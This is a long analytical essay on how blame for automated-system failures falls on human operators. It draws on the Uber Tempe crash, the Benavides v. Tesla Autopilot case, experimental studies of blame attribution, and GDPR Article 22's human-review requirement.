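At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the Uber car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, uses the software's logs to reconstruct its decisions and video from inside the car to reconstruct where Vasquez was looking.

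| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
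| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken over | Turns the wheel |

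The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although its training course prepared safety drivers for them.

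When a hazard called for hard braking, the software waited one second before acting. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, but it did not warn the driver. It then braked as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, as in Herzberg's case, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

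Uber's car depended on its driver most when a collision was imminent. Uber expected her to notice the danger herself, since an alert a fifth of a second before impact comes too late for anyone to act on.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo's own safety systems, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, might have avoided Herzberg or reduced the speed of the impact. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. With automatic braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection for speeds of up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going, so the real system could have done worse. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, also tested the same model on a closed course at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The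 car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber and Volvo said the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. These were real obstacles, but the companies overcame them within nine months. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the Volvo systems stayed on.

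Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one. Originally, one watched the road and the other recorded the car's behaviour on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez had started her training as a recorder and switched to the combined job on October 25, 2017, less than five months before the crash.

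The NTSB saw the second employee as a safeguard who could spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties. Having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it awkward for the driver to keep looking at a phone.

A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the company's phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Nobody had reported her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

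Those 18 cases show that Uber knew its drivers used phones. Because it found those cases with little checking, it had good reason to suspect there were more.

Arizona required very little of Uber. Under an executive order of March 1, 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to tell the state's transportation department in writing that they met certain requirements. Uber was exempt because its cars had drivers. The department had no process for checking these statements, so one from Uber might have changed nothing. But the exemption was based on the assumption that a car was safe enough if somebody was sitting in it.

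### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by not assessing risks adequately, not supervising its drivers effectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine less carefully. The NTSB traced all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture. At the time of the crash, the self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state transportation department's insufficient oversight.

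The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, but the format of its reports still ranks causes. NHPR's report on the end of the criminal case, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, called Vasquez's failure the "main cause".

This ranking fits poorly with the NTSB's own analysis, which describes Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". If a job typically makes people inattentive, creating it without safeguards explains the crash at least as well as the worker's behaviour does. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to this view in a separate statement. He wrote that the crash was predictable except for its exact time and place, and he attributed Vasquez's behaviour to the 73 times she had completed the same route.

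But complacency is a weaker explanation for Vasquez's inattention if she was watching a television show, because then her attention had not simply drifted. Records from the streaming service show that her account began playing the show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and played it continuously until after the crash.

### The case against Rafaela Vasquez

The Tempe police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could be charged, but described this view as preliminary. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber as a corporation and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony.

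On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, an undesignated felony. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

According to NHPR, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame. He argued that a crash was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the car without a second employee.

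The plea also left unsettled what Vasquez was looking at before the crash. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she was not. The in-car video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip and later looking repeatedly in that direction. Her lawyers instead said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which was open to a messaging program that Uber employees used.

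On either account, she was looking at a phone instead of the road. The lawyers' version would shift more blame to Uber if the company expected drivers to read messages while the car was moving. But Uber's written policy banned phone use, and no trial tested either account.

### How much of the blame was hers

The evidence against Vasquez is stronger than it was when Elish wrote about the crash. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary report and accepted that the driver might have been looking at the touchscreen. The final report rules that out. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

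The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The streetlights were bright enough, and nothing blocked the view. The car's video makes the road look much darker than it did to investigators who visited at the same time of night.

Those two to four seconds are probably generous for someone supervising a machine. Anyone driving the car would brake on seeing a person in the road, but a safety driver first has to decide whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. The research on handoffs suggests that some attentive safety drivers would have reacted too late. But Vasquez had been looking away for about five seconds, so she never had the chance to decide whether the car would brake.

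She was also unlucky. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident. Her glance before the fatal crash lasted about five seconds and began less than half a second before the software first detected Herzberg. If a driver's fault lies in taking the risk, she was more at fault for the earlier glance.

Endangerment therefore seems to describe what Vasquez did better than negligent homicide does, because it concerns the risk she created. Her sentence was also mild for a crash in which someone died. On this evidence, she deserves real blame.

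The same reasoning applies to Uber, though. Its decisions about braking, staffing and supervision created a risk on every trip. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so it had far more experience of what could go wrong than any one driver. It also had more time to think, and it knew about the phones. After the crash, it put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, both of which it could have done before the crash.

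Vasquez was at fault, but she was also a moral crumple zone in a limited sense, because she alone was held criminally responsible for a death to which, according to the NTSB, several organisations had contributed. A poor safety culture is not automatically a crime, and prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons for not charging the company.

### Autopilot's promise and its instructions

Unlike a safety driver, a Tesla owner is not paid to watch the road, does not get three weeks of training, and has no supervisor who can review a recording. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching and is responsible for what the car does.

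In a 2015 statement cited by Elish, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car was almost at the point where drivers could take their hands off the wheel. But he added that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility", and that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert. Tesla also proposed that year that drivers authorise each automatic lane change by using the turn signal.

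It is reasonable to ask drivers to pay attention when the software cannot be trusted alone. But drivers who are also told that the car can nearly drive itself have less reason to watch it closely, and if they crash, the company can say it warned them.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause. By 2019 it had reached the same conclusion about a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, involving another car with the same level of automation. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers of such cars find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

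Owners can also face prosecution. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, he was going through an intersection at 62 mph when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His car hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo, 26, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

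McGee settled with the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's estate, and the case against Tesla went to trial in a federal court in Miami. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence's perspective, the court had already dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and of a manufacturing defect (a fault in how Tesla built this particular car). The main remaining questions were whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's public statements about it justified punitive damages.

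The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it let McGee use the system on an unsuitable road, checked his attention only through his hands on the wheel, and had automatic braking that did not respond to a vehicle parked off the road. Early autopilot cases often depended on whether the device had malfunctioned, but under these theories the jury could find a defect in a system that had worked as its makers intended.

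In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette Law School reports. Tesla still has to pay about $243 million, because this split applies only to the compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiffs' losses.

Tesla has to pay 33% of the losses, but not the 67% that the jury assigned to McGee. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owes him $23.1 million. Tesla owes Benavides's estate $19.5 million, which implies losses of about $59 million. Tesla's share of the combined losses is about $43 million out of roughly $129 million.

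The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, more than four-fifths of what the company owes. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's share of the responsibility did not reduce them.

### Tesla's case for blaming the driver

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had been speeding in the dark while talking on the phone, and his foot on the accelerator overrode the car's cruise control. He kept pressing it as he searched for the phone and drove through a stop sign. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla said that it had clearly and repeatedly warned of Autopilot's limits, that McGee had neither read nor followed the warnings, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

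McGee was pressing the accelerator, which is the best fact in Tesla's favour because better automatic braking might have achieved little against it. He also had more control than Vasquez, since he was holding the wheel and setting the speed. This makes him a weak example of a moral crumple zone, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the responsibility.

Under the plaintiffs' other two theories, which do not depend on the brakes, McGee might not have felt free to look for his phone if Autopilot had refused to work on Card Sound Road or had reacted earlier to his inattention. Tesla said this was speculation by the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings. It is hard to prove what a careless driver would have done in a different car, including that he would have driven just as badly without Autopilot.

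Tesla's point that McGee had not read the warnings helps it argue that better warnings would have made no difference. But it also means that he never read Tesla's written instruction to stay responsible, so the company's public statements may have shaped his idea of Autopilot more than its manual did. Tesla argued that Musk's statements were about future cars and should not have been put before the jury.

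The claim that no car of 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted is less persuasive than it sounds, because the whole industry may have been careless and some of the technology already existed. In 2018 drivers could switch on Uber's system only on routes the company had mapped, and from that December its cars monitored where the driver was looking. Engineers therefore knew how to restrict automation to certain roads and to detect a driver who looked away. Uber had only a small test fleet on a few routes, though, so it might not have been easy for Tesla to do the same for every customer.

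Tesla also warned that verdicts like this one would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, since any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. This is a serious argument if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it contributes to, but one lawsuit cannot settle whether it does. Even if it does, that would not justify selling Autopilot with claims that make drivers less careful.

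### The verdict on appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that she found nothing new in Tesla's arguments to justify a new trial. Tesla had objected to evidence about other crashes and denied that it had shown the reckless disregard for life that Florida law requires for punitive damages. It had also asked her to at least reduce the punitive award, arguing that Florida law caps it at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution caps it at that share, about $43 million.

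Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026 the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again argued that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026).

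The appeal judges could overturn the finding of liability without deciding whether 33% is the right figure. In its motion, Tesla describes the test as whether a reasonable jury had a legally sufficient basis for its verdict. The judges could also uphold that finding but reduce the punitive damages, which would cost the plaintiffs most of the money and leave Tesla liable.

The verdict has already had some effect on other cases. Tesla has since settled at least four more lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, according to Jalopnik, which cites the news site Electrek. Settlements pay victims sooner and avoid the risk of a trial, but then no jury decides how much of the responsibility was the driver's.

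### Other road users

People who never touched the automated system can also absorb blame for its failures. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB found enough methamphetamine in her blood to strongly indicate impairment. It was fair to list her actions among the causes. But Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber still tested software that did not account for them. The median beside the crash site also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, despite signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death.

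Elish similarly suggests that the motorists who rear-ended Google's self-driving cars may have taken the blame for a misunderstanding between driver and machine.

Uber's test cars had a similar pattern of collisions. According to the NTSB, they were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight more. Uber tested in several cities, so the streets of Palo Alto cannot fully explain such collisions.

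This is still weak evidence that the cars' driving was to blame. Rear-end collisions are common among ordinary cars, and a company that records everything its test cars do will count minor bumps that other drivers never report. A fair comparison would need the rate of rear-end collisions, including minor ones, for human drivers on the same roads.

Uber's braking pause shows that when a company decides how readily its cars brake, it is partly deciding which people outside the car bear the risk. A car that brakes hard for hazards that aren't there is more likely to be hit from behind, and the driver behind will usually get the blame. Pausing to confirm the hazard reduces that risk but makes the car more likely to hit a pedestrian.

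## What experiments show about whom people blame

Elish argued from famous accidents and the headlines about them. Every accident has its own facts, so these cases cannot show whether the public blamed an operator for being the only human present or for something like watching a television show at the wheel. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one fact at a time, such as whether a human or a machine was driving. Researchers write vignettes, which are short stories about an invented accident, and ask people to rate how much each party is to blame.

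### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about cars with two drivers. One, the main driver, controls the car, while a back-up driver monitors and intervenes if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. A machine with a human back-up resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human with a machine back-up resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can take over in an emergency. The first study also included cars with two human drivers or two machines.

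In one version of the story, the main driver was on a safe course until the back-up driver swerved into a pedestrian. Only the back-up driver had made a mistake, and people blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's blame rating on a scale of 0 to 100. In the other version, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the back-up driver failed to swerve away. Both drivers had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

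| Study | People in the comparison | Material | Human's rating minus machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Short story in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Imitation newspaper article | 2.6 points |

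The gap came largely from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 when its back-up was another machine, but 57 for the same mistake when its back-up was a human. The presence of a human protected the machine, which is close to what Elish describes. Participants in the first two studies answered in 2017, before the Tempe crash, so coverage of it cannot explain their answers.

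Being the main driver rather than the back-up had little consistent effect on how much blame a driver received. People therefore seem to have made little allowance for how hard it is to watch a machine and catch its mistakes.

The bias appears in all five studies, but the gap is smallest in the national sample, which gives the best estimate of public opinion. That gap is only a quarter the size of the one in the fourth study, which used the same kind of material, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the national sample, a machine that was the main driver scored about 66 out of 100, and a human in the same role about 68.5, so the bias may be slight among the general public. Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to absolve car makers when both drivers make a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. The national scores give that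 prediction little support, because respondents still put much of the blame on the machine.

### A driver with no time to take over

A human who is blamed only as much as the machine can still be blamed too much, if the human had no real chance to act. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people take this into account. Each of 250 participants with driving licences read one of five stories. In every story, a partly automated car drives well for a long time, then reaches a situation it cannot handle and alerts its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails and the car crashes. Depending on the story, Robyn had been paying full attention, using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming.

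Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn, the driver. In the researchers' statistical model, Robyn's responsibility rating was about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. Participants held Robyn about as responsible for daydreaming as for deciding to read the news.

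A study of this size could have missed a small effect of ability, but not a large one. Even at the upper end of the researchers' margin of error, people would assign only about 12 fewer points of responsibility to a driver they considered 50 points less able. The researchers argue that responsibility should not exceed ability, which would require a much larger reduction.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. Participants had to work out for themselves that Robyn could not have avoided the crash, because the stories left this out. They also rated how "responsible" each party was, and Porter and colleagues point out that the word has several meanings. Someone who gave Robyn 90 points may have meant only that supervising the car was Robyn's job.

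The participants' explanations suggest that many did mean something like this. They wrote that drivers should supervise the car, had chosen to use it and ought to know what the manual requires. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held the driver less responsible. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and the researchers had not told them how badly people supervise automation. Some of the blame may therefore come from ignorance, which an expert witness could correct, though Beckers and colleagues leave open whether the information would change people's minds.

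### A manual mode that nobody could use

Some automated systems have a manual mode, which lets a person take back control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that people blame the human more when such a mode exists, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it.

Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of the experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that was safer than a human driver. It swerved into traffic by mistake and badly hurt two people. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it had a manual mode but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more, on seven-point scales covering moral responsibility, criticism, punishment and anger, and held the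 manufacturer less liable. Dinerstein reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

The pattern was the same for a robot surgeon that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI system that missed a cancer on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings. A manual mode moved some of the blame to the human, but in every case people still held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable.

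An owner whose car has a manual mode chose not to use it, so the mode has some relevance to blame. But the car was safer than a human driver, so the autonomous mode was the careful choice. Blaming the owner for that choice resembles how managers at the Israeli dairy blamed an imaginary operator for rightly trusting a sensor. In a later experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, they saw the human as more of a cause and found it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented the accident.

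People want a manual mode even though it exposes them to blame. Most of a group of 97 Americans preferred a car with one, although it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better. A manufacturer can therefore please its customers and reduce its own share of the blame by offering a manual mode. This can happen without any plan to shift blame, although Elish and Hwang suspected designers of leaving drivers just enough control to be at fault.

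### People who work with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about office work rather than driving, each with between 296 and 602 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two had caused it.

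People held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI system rather than a human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. The effect ranged from small to fairly large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the fourth experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 when working with an AI system and 45.3 when working with a human. This is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

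Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the AI system had less autonomy than a human colleague. This belief helped to explain the difference, but beliefs about whether the system had a mind did not. The researchers did not register their plans in advance. All four experiments involved bank loans, so the effect needs testing in other settings.

If an AI system cannot be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues assume, someone else may have to take the responsibility a human colleague would have borne. That could be the employee, so the extra responsibility is not necessarily a mistake. It could also be the bank that chose the system or the company that built it. The employee should bear more only if working with a machine gave the employee more control, and nothing in the story suggests that it did.

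Doing the job may change how operators judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had a few seconds to choose from six actions. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

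Participants who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They could have rejected that option, but they did not see this as a real choice. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Those with one option also made the best decisions before the final crash, because the AI system had left them only the correct action.

Those participants felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer who had restricted them any more responsible. Faas and colleagues studied amateurs whose mistakes had no real consequences, but their results suggest a conflict between operators and observers. Arnestad's participants blamed people who had a barely usable option, while these overseers discounted such an option when it was their own.

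Professionals may blame themselves more. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* is a November 2026 survey of 34 fire-service personnel at one station in Himeji, Japan. Respondents imagined an ambulance that drives itself, so that the crew need not touch the wheel or pedals, and chose who would be most responsible for a crash.

| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
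|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 people (61.8%) | 19 people (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 people (23.5%) | 9 people (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 people (14.7%) | 6 people (17.6%) |

Respondents trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, but 30 of the 34 held the same party responsible for a crash in both emergency and non-emergency driving. The 18 who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. These respondents did the same job as the crew, who might be treating a patient when the ambulance crashed.

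This may reflect a strong sense of professional duty more than a judgement about control. The questionnaire did not specify what caused the crash or whether the crew could have intervened, and only one respondent had used a highly automated driving service. Another respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

### When the machine gets more of the blame

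Other experiments seem to contradict this. In two studies reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and blamed both more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complex ones.

Awad worked on both this paper and the earlier one, and their results are compatible. In this paper, people compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. The earlier experiments also found that people judged a machine harshly when it drove alone. In the second of those experiments, a fully automated car scored 75.6, while a machine that made the same mistake with a human back-up scored 59.5. People seem to judge a machine less severely when there is a human to share the blame.

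People can also be readier to credit a machine than to blame it. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people held AI driving assistants partly responsible for outcomes while still regarding them as tools. PsyPost (2023) reports that the assistants received more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, and that human drivers did not. Longin suggested that people apply looser standards when nobody gets hurt. This asymmetry would help people keep believing that the machine worked and that the failure was human.

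An AI system can even absorb blame that would have fallen on a person. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students chat by phone with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair had to rank nine people for five places on a lifeboat. With some students, the partner refused to agree on anything. Half the students used an ordinary messaging app, and half used one in which an AI system suggested short replies.

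When the conversation failed, students using the ordinary app gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, compared with 64.0% among students using the AI app. The share students gave themselves did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most gave the AI system little or nothing, so the researchers left out the extreme answers and put its typical share at 7.5%. When the conversation succeeded, the AI system's share was not reliably above zero.

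The partner never used the AI system's suggestions, so the system did not cause the partner's uncooperative behaviour. The students could not know this, and they may have blamed the system for messages that a person had written. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In two studies with 399 people, readers treated a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

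Hohenstein and Jung call the AI system a moral crumple zone, which reverses Elish's use of the term. But an AI system loses nothing when people blame it, so "scapegoat", which they also use, fits better. The two groups whose conversations failed had only 24 students each and used different apps. The experiment still shows that people do not automatically blame the human, though the students' partner, unlike a safety driver, had no duty to supervise the machine.

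### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement depends on who made the mistake and whether anyone was supposed to catch it. People put most of the blame on a machine that wrongly overrides a careful human, but they tend to blame the human more when the human has failed to correct a machine. Beckers and colleagues note that in other studies, where the driver could not override the car, people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker. The duty to supervise probably also matters. Robyn had to watch the road, and people blamed Robyn far more than the manufacturer. The owner of the fully autonomous car had no such duty, and people held the manufacturer more liable even when the car had a manual mode.

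The format of the question can also create or hide a shift in blame. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw a human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that they also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Hohenstein and Jung had students divide 100% of the blame and listed the AI system only for those who had used it. Adding a third party to the list may therefore explain some of the 19-point drop in the partner's share, but it cannot explain all of it, because the students' own share did not fall.

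A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so people who would blame the system have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 American participants acted as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI system, the company deploying it and the system. Just over a third assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

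When the AI system could not be blamed, its share of the blame did not always go entirely to the deploying company. In many cases, at least some of it went to the user or the victim. The researchers call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, depending on how they calculated it. That range is too wide to establish how common the problem is. Still, the finding shows that a survey with "the AI" among its answers can understate how much people would blame the user and the victim if they were on a jury.

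People can also answer questions about blame and compensation differently. The same paper cites an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Someone can, without contradiction, think the driver behaved worse and want the manufacturer to compensate the victim.

### From vignettes to courts and employers

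Participants in a vignette study all read the same few facts, whereas jurors in a trial hear the parties dispute the facts and experts explain how the machine works, then argue with each other before they decide. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders can also influence how the public reacts to a real crash. They think judgements about other people's conduct may carry over fairly well from invented cases to real ones, but the evidence they cite is mixed.

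Research on real jurors gives some reason to doubt that juries will be lenient with companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites work by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. The Key Largo jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and still punished Tesla heavily, and no one could have predicted both results from a single rating of blame.

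Experiments with jurors also miss some of the most important decisions, which are made before a jury meets. By then, a prosecutor has chosen whom to charge, or a plaintiff has chosen whom to sue and perhaps settled with somebody. In Tempe, Uber never faced a criminal jury, so it did not matter how one would have compared the company with its driver.

The experiments provide even less evidence about how employers assign blame. A manager investigating an accident has records that no vignette contains, can dismiss the operator, and may have approved the system that failed. Online participants have no such interest in the answer. The Himeji survey and the dairy interviews did include people inside an organisation, most of whom held the operator responsible. But there were only 39 of them, they were judging imaginary events, and nobody's job depended on their answers.

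## Laws that require a human in the loop

Uber chose to put a safety driver in its test cars, but legislators have responded to automated decisions by requiring other organisations to keep a human in the loop, a person who must approve, monitor or be able to override what an automated system does. These laws exist to protect the people whom the decisions affect, such as loan applicants, job candidates and benefit claimants, but they can also turn an employee into a moral crumple zone.

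Suppose a benefits office buys software that judges whether claims are valid. The law does not let the office leave the decision to the software alone, so it employs a reviewer to approve each result. The software rejects the claim of a woman who missed three appointments because she was in hospital, and the reviewer approves the rejection. The woman can now blame the reviewer, who had the authority to change the decision, as well as the office and its supplier.

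Reviewers may still be worth having if they catch enough of the software's mistakes. But the office benefits from having them even if they catch none, because it can claim that a person made the decision.

### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

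The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. An organisation that adds a reviewer can argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated, so the article does not apply. If the reviewer approves every decision the system makes, an applicant who consented to automation could be worse off than with no reviewer, because the decision is just as automated in practice but the applicant has lost the article's right to contest it.

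European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole with guidance that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot always escape the Article by having a clerk sign the refusal. But an applicant cannot easily find out how strongly a clerk relied on a score.

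The legal duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It may have to pay compensation, and regulators can fine it. An employee who reviews decisions for the controller has no duties under Article 22.

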